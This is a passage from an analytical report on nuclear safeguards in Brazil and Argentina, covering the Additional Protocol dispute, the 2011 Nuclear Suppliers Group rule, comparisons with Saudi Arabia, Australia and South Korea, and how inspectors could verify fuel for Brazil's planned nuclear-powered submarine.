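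Hibbs suggests that Brazil may also object because the protocol would require it to disclose any stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal that it had processed undeclared nuclear material in the past. A government might hesitate for that reason even if it had nothing to hide today. Hibbs cites no document or official for this explanation, and Brazil has not offered it, so it remains a plausible suspicion, like those raised by the covered centrifuges.

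Jonas and colleagues mention another complaint, that the protocol would impose unnecessary costs and stifle commercial nuclear development. Reporting on mines, workshops and research would take work, but most countries with nuclear power have accepted that burden, and Brazil already supports two inspectorates.

### The suppliers' rule of 2011

The strongest outside pressure on Brazil came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member governments coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. Since 1978 its guidelines had asked members only to "exercise restraint" in selling technology for enrichment or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. In 2004 the members began negotiating a more specific rule, and many wanted to make the protocol a requirement for buyers.

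In 2008 the United States led the drafting of new Nuclear Suppliers Group rules on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group decides by consensus, so Argentina and Brazil, both members, could each block a rule. To accommodate them, the November 2008 draft required a buyer to have either an Additional Protocol or a regional arrangement that would "achieve the same objective", which meant ABACC. Turkey's unrelated objections held up agreement in June 2010. Goldschmidt urged the group to delete the clause, arguing that a regional arrangement was not equivalent to a protocol.

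All 46 members agreed on a final text at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2011. The text requires a buyer to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this," to implement suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA. These may include "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the IAEA's Board has approved. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed the new criteria.

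The text no longer included the claim that ABACC achieves the same objective. The words "pending this" make the regional arrangement an acceptable alternative only until a protocol is in force. But the rule sets no deadline, and more than fifteen years later Brazil and Argentina can still rely on it.

Jonas and colleagues, one of whom chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, defend the compromise. They read it as a judgement that Argentina and Brazil would not misuse what they bought, since both already had enrichment and reprocessing technology and ABACC had a good record. They do not think the NSG regarded ABACC as equal to the protocol. Their account explains the politics well, but it passes over the main danger of selling enrichment technology, which is also where ABACC is weakest. The buyer may copy the technology in a plant nobody knows about.

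On balance, the rule reduced the pressure on Brazil by removing the most likely commercial penalty for refusing to sign, although individual suppliers could still turn Brazil down. Brazil gained little in practice, because it had its own centrifuges, but it gained more diplomatically, because it could say that the world's main nuclear exporters, including the United States, accepted its existing safeguards even for the most sensitive trade. The rule also did not lead quickly to the wider requirement that Hibbs wanted, which would have made the protocol a condition of every nuclear import. A decade later, the Center on Global Energy Policy (2021) was still examining the protocol as a condition of supply.

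In return for this relief, Brazil joined a consensus that the protocol is the normal standard for buyers of enrichment technology. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that a protocol cannot be a condition of nuclear trade.

### Argentina's half of the refusal

Argentina has no protocol either, but it has said much less than Brazil about why. Hibbs found in 2010 that it had offered little explanation, although it had joined Brazil in opposing the NSG condition. Its policy has not always followed Brazil's. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995, three years before Brazil, because it hoped membership would win it trust and better access to foreign technology, while Brazil saw less to gain.

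Either Argentina or Brazil could probably sign an additional protocol alone, though neither has tested this. Charlier (2019), a presentation for the IAEA, explains that an additional protocol has to be attached to an existing safeguards agreement. In this case that is the Quadripartite Agreement, which has four parties, so a joint protocol that gave ABACC new duties would need Brazil's consent. But Argentina could seek a separate protocol with the IAEA that covered only Argentine territory and left the Quadripartite Agreement unchanged. Treaties do not ordinarily bind countries that have not joined them, so this protocol would impose nothing on Brazil, and Brazil's veto over amendments should not apply.

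The political obstacles are greater. If Argentina signed the protocol first, Brazil would have to defend the two-country ABACC system as sufficient after its partner had decided it was not. Argentina would also lose the reassurance that it accepts no more inspection than its old rival. If Brazil signed first, Argentina would have few arguments for staying out.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and an Argentine diplomat, made the case for additional protocols to Argentina and Brazil in July 2021, at ABACC's thirtieth anniversary event in Rio de Janeiro. According to the IAEA's account, Grossi praised ABACC for helping to end a potentially disastrous arms race, but said the growth of both nuclear programmes "asks for a strengthened ABACC and commensurate safeguards verification". He said that concluding additional protocols would be a move in that direction, and that the IAEA would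 help when the two countries were ready. Felipe Solá, Argentina's foreign minister, said at the event that the material under ABACC's verification corresponded to around 4,000 nuclear weapons. Grossi set no deadline or penalty, and neither country has signed an additional protocol.

Argentina is negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States to replace one that expires in October 2027. US law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. After talks in Washington in February 2026, the two governments promised to finish the text quickly and endorsed IAEA safeguards in general terms, but did not mention the Additional Protocol (Argentina's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee*, 2026). By August the technical details were settled and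 Argentina hoped to sign before the end of the year, according to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026), which did not mention the protocol either.

There is therefore no public evidence that the protocol is part of these talks. Washington may have raised it privately, but its recent agreement with Saudi Arabia shows that it does not always insist on the protocol. Argentina's commercial plans could still change how it weighs the protocol, because a country that wants to sell reactors abroad has more to gain from a stronger IAEA finding than one that mainly wants to protect its own centrifuges. Argentina presented a strategy for exporting nuclear technology at the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September 2026 (Caldero, *Argentina Takes Its Nuclear Export Plan to Vienna*, 2026) and is seeking a place in the American nuclear supply chain (iProfesional,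 *Argentina y Estados Unidos mantuvieron reuniones para una cooperación nuclear*, 2026).

### The Saudi comparison

The agreement the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 would allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium without requiring it to accept the protocol. In September Grossi called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said the IAEA would have very similar powers over sensitive Saudi activities, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). On 18 November he called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome".

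Reuters had seen the safeguards text, which still needed approval from the IAEA's Board, while the US agreement needed approval from Congress. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, inspectors could go anywhere on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, the same notice periods as in the Additional Protocol. But they would gain no such right to visit undeclared sites, the power that would help most in finding a secret plant.

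Brazil can now ask why it should sign the protocol if the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, is satisfied with less from Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. Grossi has a partial answer, because he limited his praise to "the specific agreement we have" and acknowledged that the protocol provides more access. He is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least to accept his candidacy, so his endorsement may not be a purely technical judgement.

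Saudi Arabia compares better than Brazil in two respects. Its programme is at an early stage, while Brazil has working enrichment plants and a navy that knows how to build more centrifuges, so Brazil has far more of the skills needed for a hidden plant. Saudi Arabia would allow inspectors anywhere on its declared sites, whereas inspectors on routine IAEA visits to Brazil can go only to agreed points. Brazil could voluntarily offer the same access without signing the protocol or giving up its position on disarmament.

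## Safeguarding the fuel of a nuclear-powered submarine

Brazil's navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and inspectors cannot follow its fuel to sea. The boat, the Álvaro Alberto, will carry only conventional weapons. It is part of PROSUB, a submarine programme that Brazil runs with France and that also covers four diesel-electric submarines. In Pesquisa FAPESP (2025), a Brazilian science magazine, the navy's director of nuclear development named the six countries that can build nuclear submarines today: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India, all of which have nuclear weapons.

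In a working paper for the NPT's review conference, Brazil (2022) gave its reasons for wanting a nuclear-powered submarine. It has rights over about 4.5 million square kilometres of sea, which supply about 85% of its oil and 75% of its gas, and 95% of its foreign trade travels by sea. It also expects civilian industry to benefit from the technology. Prestige is also a motive, as President Lula said in August 2026 that the submarine would put Brazil alongside the countries on the UN Security Council, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula defende submarino nuclear* (2026). That motive is in tension with Brazil's complaints about the privileges of the nuclear-armed states.

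France is helping Brazil only with the submarine's non-nuclear parts. After press reports in March 2024 that France would keep helping with the nuclear-powered submarine, the IAEA asked France for details. France replied that it had worked on the conventional components since 2008, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), GOV/INF/2024/13. The Brazilian navy is developing the reactor itself and building a land-based prototype, Labgene, to test it. Brazil will also make the fuel, using low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235.

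The submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late, and the navy says it needs another US$194 million a year (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). Work on the hull continues, and in September 2026 the state company NUCLEP finished its share of a trial section that tests materials and welding before the real hull sections are built (Petronotícias, *A NUCLEP DÁ UM PASSO A FRENTE*). The delay gives negotiators more time, but they don't have until 2038, because the prototype needs fuel before the submarine does.

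### Following the fuel

The fuel starts out under ordinary safeguards. Brazil has told the IAEA that it will make the fuel in plants that the IAEA and ABACC already inspect, so inspectors can draw up the same uranium balance at the enrichment stage as at Resende. The new difficulty is the enrichment level. Fuel for Brazil's power stations stays below 5%, while submarine fuel could go well above that and still count as low-enriched. Higher enrichment lets a reactor run longer between refuellings, but the uranium then needs less further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

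*Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) proposes continuous enrichment monitors at these plants and a material balance every month instead of every year. It also proposes measures for each later stage. These are the proposals of one expert, a former IAEA official, and Brazil has not agreed to them.

At the fabrication plant, workers turn the uranium into solid fuel and seal it inside metal elements. Inspectors can easily measure the uranium only until the elements are closed, by weighing it and sending samples to a laboratory. Afterwards they have to count elements and take radiation readings from outside. But the shape and composition of the elements can reveal how the reactor performs, so the navy has reason to hide them. The IAEA has proposed technical measures to protect classified information about the fuel. One workable approach would be to measure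 the uranium before it takes its final shape, then track numbered elements in sealed containers.

The fuel then goes into a reactor. At Labgene, inspectors could watch the loading, count the fuel elements and seal the reactor vessel. Because the prototype stays in one place, they could return to check the seals unless secrecy prevented it.

Inspectors could count the fuel elements in the same way as they are loaded into the submarine, then seal the hatch of the reactor compartment. A camera transmitting from sea could give away the boat's position, and even a public schedule of inspections would reveal something about its patrols. However, a crew could hardly unload a reactor at sea, since the job needs heavy lifting gear and shielding against intense radiation, so monitoring matters more in port. Rauf suggests checking the seals during every port call longer than seven days, and at least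 quarterly while the boat is in Brazilian waters. An intact seal would indicate that no fuel had been removed through the hatch since the previous check.

The fuel is most exposed during refuelling, which Rauf expects every seven to ten years or less. Workers open the reactor and replace the spent elements with fresh ones. Inspectors who were present throughout could match each element to its number. If they saw only the totals before and after, they would need to know how much energy the reactor had produced to work out how much uranium-235 should be left, because a reactor, unlike an enrichment plant, destroys uranium-235 as it runs. That information would reveal a good deal about the submarine's movements.

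A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose a reactor that produces 50 megawatts of heat at full power runs at an average of a quarter of that for seven years (2,555 days):

50 MW × 25% × 2,555 days ≈ 32,000 megawatt-days

32,000 megawatt-days × 1.2 grams ≈ 38 kg of uranium-235 consumed

If the reactor burns half its uranium-235 before refuelling, a fresh core would hold about 77 kg. That is close to the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount the agency aims not to lose track of. The estimate rests on assumptions, not published figures for the Brazilian core, and the real number could be quite different. A fleet would multiply the amount of uranium-235 to be tracked. In March 2026 Alexandre Rabello de Faria, the admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear development, argued for three boats so that one could always be at sea, according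 to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*.

Low-enriched fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, so its benchmark is three times the 25 kg for highly enriched uranium. Most countries could not do that enrichment, but Brazil has the centrifuges for it.

The spent elements cool in a pool before going into dry storage. Brazil wrote in its 2022 paper that the fuel would return to standard safeguards once it reached dry storage. On that reading, the special rules would still cover fuel in the pool, where it can stay for years after it has stopped powering the submarine. Spent fuel also contains plutonium, and the IAEA counts 8 kg of it as enough for a bomb. Brazil has no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium and says it has no plans for one. Even so, the case for secrecy is weakest at the pool, because inspectors can count elements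 under water without learning where the submarine has been. Rauf would put the pool under full safeguards with continuous surveillance.

### Article 13 and the standard agreement

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement sets the rules for the submarine's fuel. Most other countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement based on an IAEA model text, INFCIRC/153, whose paragraph 14 covers the same situation. The two provisions follow the same order but differ at important points.

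| | Article 13 | Paragraph 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Propulsion or operation of any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes, or another permitted activity agreed with the IAEA | Military activities that the agreement does not forbid |
| (a) What the state must declare | The use breaks no earlier undertaking to the IAEA, and the material will not go into nuclear explosives | The use breaks no promise to keep the material in peaceful activities, and the material will not go into nuclear explosives |
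| (b) Rules during use | Special procedures apply | The agreement's safeguards do not apply |
| (b) Return to normal | When the material enters any other nuclear activity | When the material re-enters a peaceful activity |
| (b) What the IAEA must still know | Total quantity and composition, and any exports | The same |
| (c) Limits on the arrangement | It covers timing, procedures and reporting, without IAEA approval or classified knowledge of the activity | The same |

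The third row matters most. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model text, headed "non-application of safeguards", ordinary safeguards stop while the material is in use. Article 13 of Brazil and Argentina's agreement replaces them with other measures. The two agreements also differ in their basic commitment. Under the model text, a state accepts safeguards on material in all *peaceful* activities, so a military reactor can fall outside them. Brazil and Argentina accepted safeguards on material in all nuclear activities, and their bilateral treaty classes propulsion as a peaceful use. Brazil therefore has good grounds for saying that its submarine fuel never leaves the safeguards system.

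Article 13 does not specify what the special procedures must contain. It guarantees information only on the quantity and composition of the material and on any exports. An arrangement might fit the wording whether it provided for seals, counting and regular visits or for little more than a periodic letter.

Clause (b) also leaves unclear which procedures cover fuel in the cooling pool. The special procedures apply "only while" the material is used for propulsion, which suggests that they end when the fuel leaves the reactor. But the ordinary procedures resume when the material enters another nuclear activity, and Brazil could argue that this does not happen until dry storage. The arrangement can settle this by naming the exact point at which the fuel returns to ordinary safeguards, and it also needs to name the point at which the fuel leaves them.

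### What Argentine inspectors could still verify

According to Brazil's 2022 paper, ABACC's role will include keeping records of the total quantity and composition of the material used in propulsion. The value of these records depends on who measured the material. ABACC's Argentine inspectors would be recording their own findings if they measured the uranium before fabrication and counted the finished elements, but they would be recording an unchecked figure if the navy reported the composition of a closed element.

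Argentine inspectors would still cover the enrichment plants, and they would see the fuel again once it returned to ordinary safeguards. If 100 fuel elements left and only 99 came back, ABACC would find out, although perhaps not for a decade. ABACC also takes part in design visits to the prototype. The arrangement, over which Argentina has no vote, would determine what ABACC's inspectors could check while the fuel was outside ordinary safeguards.

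### The talks since 2021

Brazil opened the process with a letter on 10 December 2021, giving the two assurances that clause (a) requires. It submitted a proposal for special procedures on 25 May 2022, and talks began the next day. Brazil described the facilities involved and listed what it regarded as classified. IAEA officials visited the sites in October, and in November the IAEA responded with a conceptual proposal designed to protect sensitive information while showing that no material had been diverted. These dates come from the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023), document GOV/INF/2023/11.

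On 9 May 2023 the IAEA wrote to ABACC to remind Brazil that it had to supply early design information for the planned facilities. Brazil sent preliminary information on 25 May, six days before the director general reported to the Board.

Cooperation then became more practical. The parties met four times between the reports of May 2023 and November 2024, and in February 2024 the IAEA ran a workshop in Brazil on designing facilities so that inspectors can do their work. In September 2024 Brazil provided updated design information for the prototype. That month the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil also tested a procedure they had developed for checking the building while protecting secret information, according to the IAEA's GOV/INF/2024/13.

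The director general reported again in November 2025. In the Board's debate, Japan's representative acknowledged that the technical talks had accelerated and that the IAEA was regularly verifying the design (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Brazil submitted a new working paper, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, as NPT/CONF.2026/WP.13, for the 2026 review conference. On 5 May 2026 Brazil told the conference that it had held regular consultations with both agencies since 2022 and that there should be "no one-size-fits-all approach" to naval propulsion. It still described the procedures as under development.

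The visible progress has been on the easier part of the problem, inspecting a reactor building before the fuel arrives. Inspectors must take care with secret information, but there is no fuel to divert yet. The IAEA has not said publicly what either side proposed for counting the fuel, sealing the submarine or monitoring a refuelling. Rauf complained in February 2026 that the IAEA's member states still had no clear picture of the procedures, although he reported that Brazil's talks seemed to have made more early progress than Australia's.

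### Whether Article 13 is a loophole

Rauf calls the exemption for submarine fuel a loophole and argues that it will leave thousands of kilograms of uranium, across several countries, "completely outside" the safeguards system. He treats the Brazilian and Australian provisions as essentially the same. Moura (2024), a retired Brazilian naval commander, disagrees, arguing that Brazil has legitimised its programme from the outset in every commitment it has signed.

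Moura is right about the law, since the negotiators named submarines in Article 13, but that does not answer the worry about verification. Rauf overstates the case against Brazil by treating special procedures as if they were no procedures. The size of the verification gap depends on an arrangement that nobody has finished and that has no precedent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) reviews the case of Canada, which planned nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled them before it needed an arrangement.

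Brazil and the IAEA at least describe the same goal. The IAEA wants to be able to reach a "credible and soundly-based conclusion" that nobody has diverted the fuel, and Brazil says the procedures will preserve that ability. The IAEA also has some leverage, because the ordinary procedures apply until the two sides agree on an arrangement for the special ones. Brazil therefore needs the agreement more urgently as the prototype nears completion.

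### What the Board must decide

The director general has promised to send the finished arrangement to the IAEA's Board "for appropriate action". The phrase leaves open whether the Board would approve the arrangement or merely take note of it. If the Board's approval were needed, its 35 member governments could reject a text that the IAEA's experts had accepted. Otherwise, the experts' judgement would be final in practice.

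Australia supported sending Brazil's arrangement to the Board, the same route its own will follow. It opposed any parallel process that might expose technical work to political influence (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). China is the main advocate of a wider process. After holding a workshop in April 2025, it called for intergovernmental discussion within the IAEA of AUKUS, the pact under which Britain and the United States will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines (Permanent Mission of China, *Chair's Summary*, 2025). China's target is Australia, but if the IAEA created a process for one country, it would be hard to avoid applying it to the next.

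A vote by the Board would be reasonable, because the first arrangement will set a pattern for later ones. The vote should be on whether inspectors can account for the fuel. Clause (c) rules out approval of the submarine itself and keeps classified details from both the Board and the inspectors, so the governors will have to rely heavily on the IAEA's technical advice however they interpret "appropriate action".

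### Whether the submarine requires an Additional Protocol

Brazil denies any link between the submarine and the Additional Protocol. It wrote in its 2022 paper that a state's right to use material for propulsion is "not contingent upon" having signed a protocol, and nothing in Article 13 contradicts this. Japan told the Board in November 2025 that it regards a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together as the current verification standard. Rauf's "critical recommendation" is that Brazil adopt a protocol.

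Brazil has a good case that safeguarding the declared fuel does not require the Additional Protocol. Seals, counts and measurements can show whether known fuel elements are still where they should be, and the protocol would add little to them. The case is weaker for undeclared activities, because the submarine would make those harder to recognise. A navy with a reactor programme has legitimate reasons to run secretive workshops, handle nuclear fuel and enrich uranium above the level that power stations need. A hidden centrifuge plant would also need less work to produce weapons-grade uranium if it started with diverted submarine fuel. The special procedures might reveal that fuel was missing, but they would not help inspectors find the plant.

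If Brazil will not sign the Additional Protocol, Rauf suggests that it write into its Subsidiary Arrangements a right for the IAEA to visit any facility connected with the submarine and to take environmental samples wherever nuclear work might occur. This would give inspectors the access that matters most here without requiring Brazil to change its policy on the protocol. The navy would still have to open its workshops, which is probably the harder concession.

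### Australia and South Korea

*Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026) pairs Brazil with Australia because they are on course to be the first countries without nuclear weapons to own such submarines. Australia told the IAEA of its plans on 15 September 2021 (IAEA, *Naval nuclear propulsion*, GOV/INF/2024/12, 2024), three months before Brazil's letter.

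The Australian and Brazilian programmes carry different risks. Australia will receive complete, welded reactor units whose fuel lasts the life of the boat, about 33 years, so there will be no refuelling to monitor. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it has an Additional Protocol, under which inspectors already visit the naval base at HMAS Stirling. But its fuel will be weapons-grade, at 93% uranium-235 or more, so uranium taken from a core would need no further enrichment for use in a weapon. Brazil's fuel is much less dangerous in itself, but Brazil will make, load, replace and store it at home, and each step needs checking.

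On the whole, Australia's fuel should be easier to verify than Brazil's, but a failure would be worse. Australia's legal terms are looser because paragraph 14 of its agreement suspends safeguards, while Article 13 of Brazil's replaces them. In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, Kitsell (2025) told the Board that the AUKUS governments' cooperation complies fully with the NPT.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that South Korea would build nuclear-powered submarines at a shipyard in Philadelphia, and in November the White House backed a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. Safeguarding the submarines' fuel will pose a problem like Australia's if the United States supplies sealed reactors, but more like Brazil's if South Korea eventually makes and replaces its own fuel. Unlike Brazil, South Korea has an Additional Protocol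 in force.

South Korea's history is also relevant to Brazil's claim that a protocol is unnecessary. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under its new protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small experiments it had never reported. By then, its comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force for almost thirty years.
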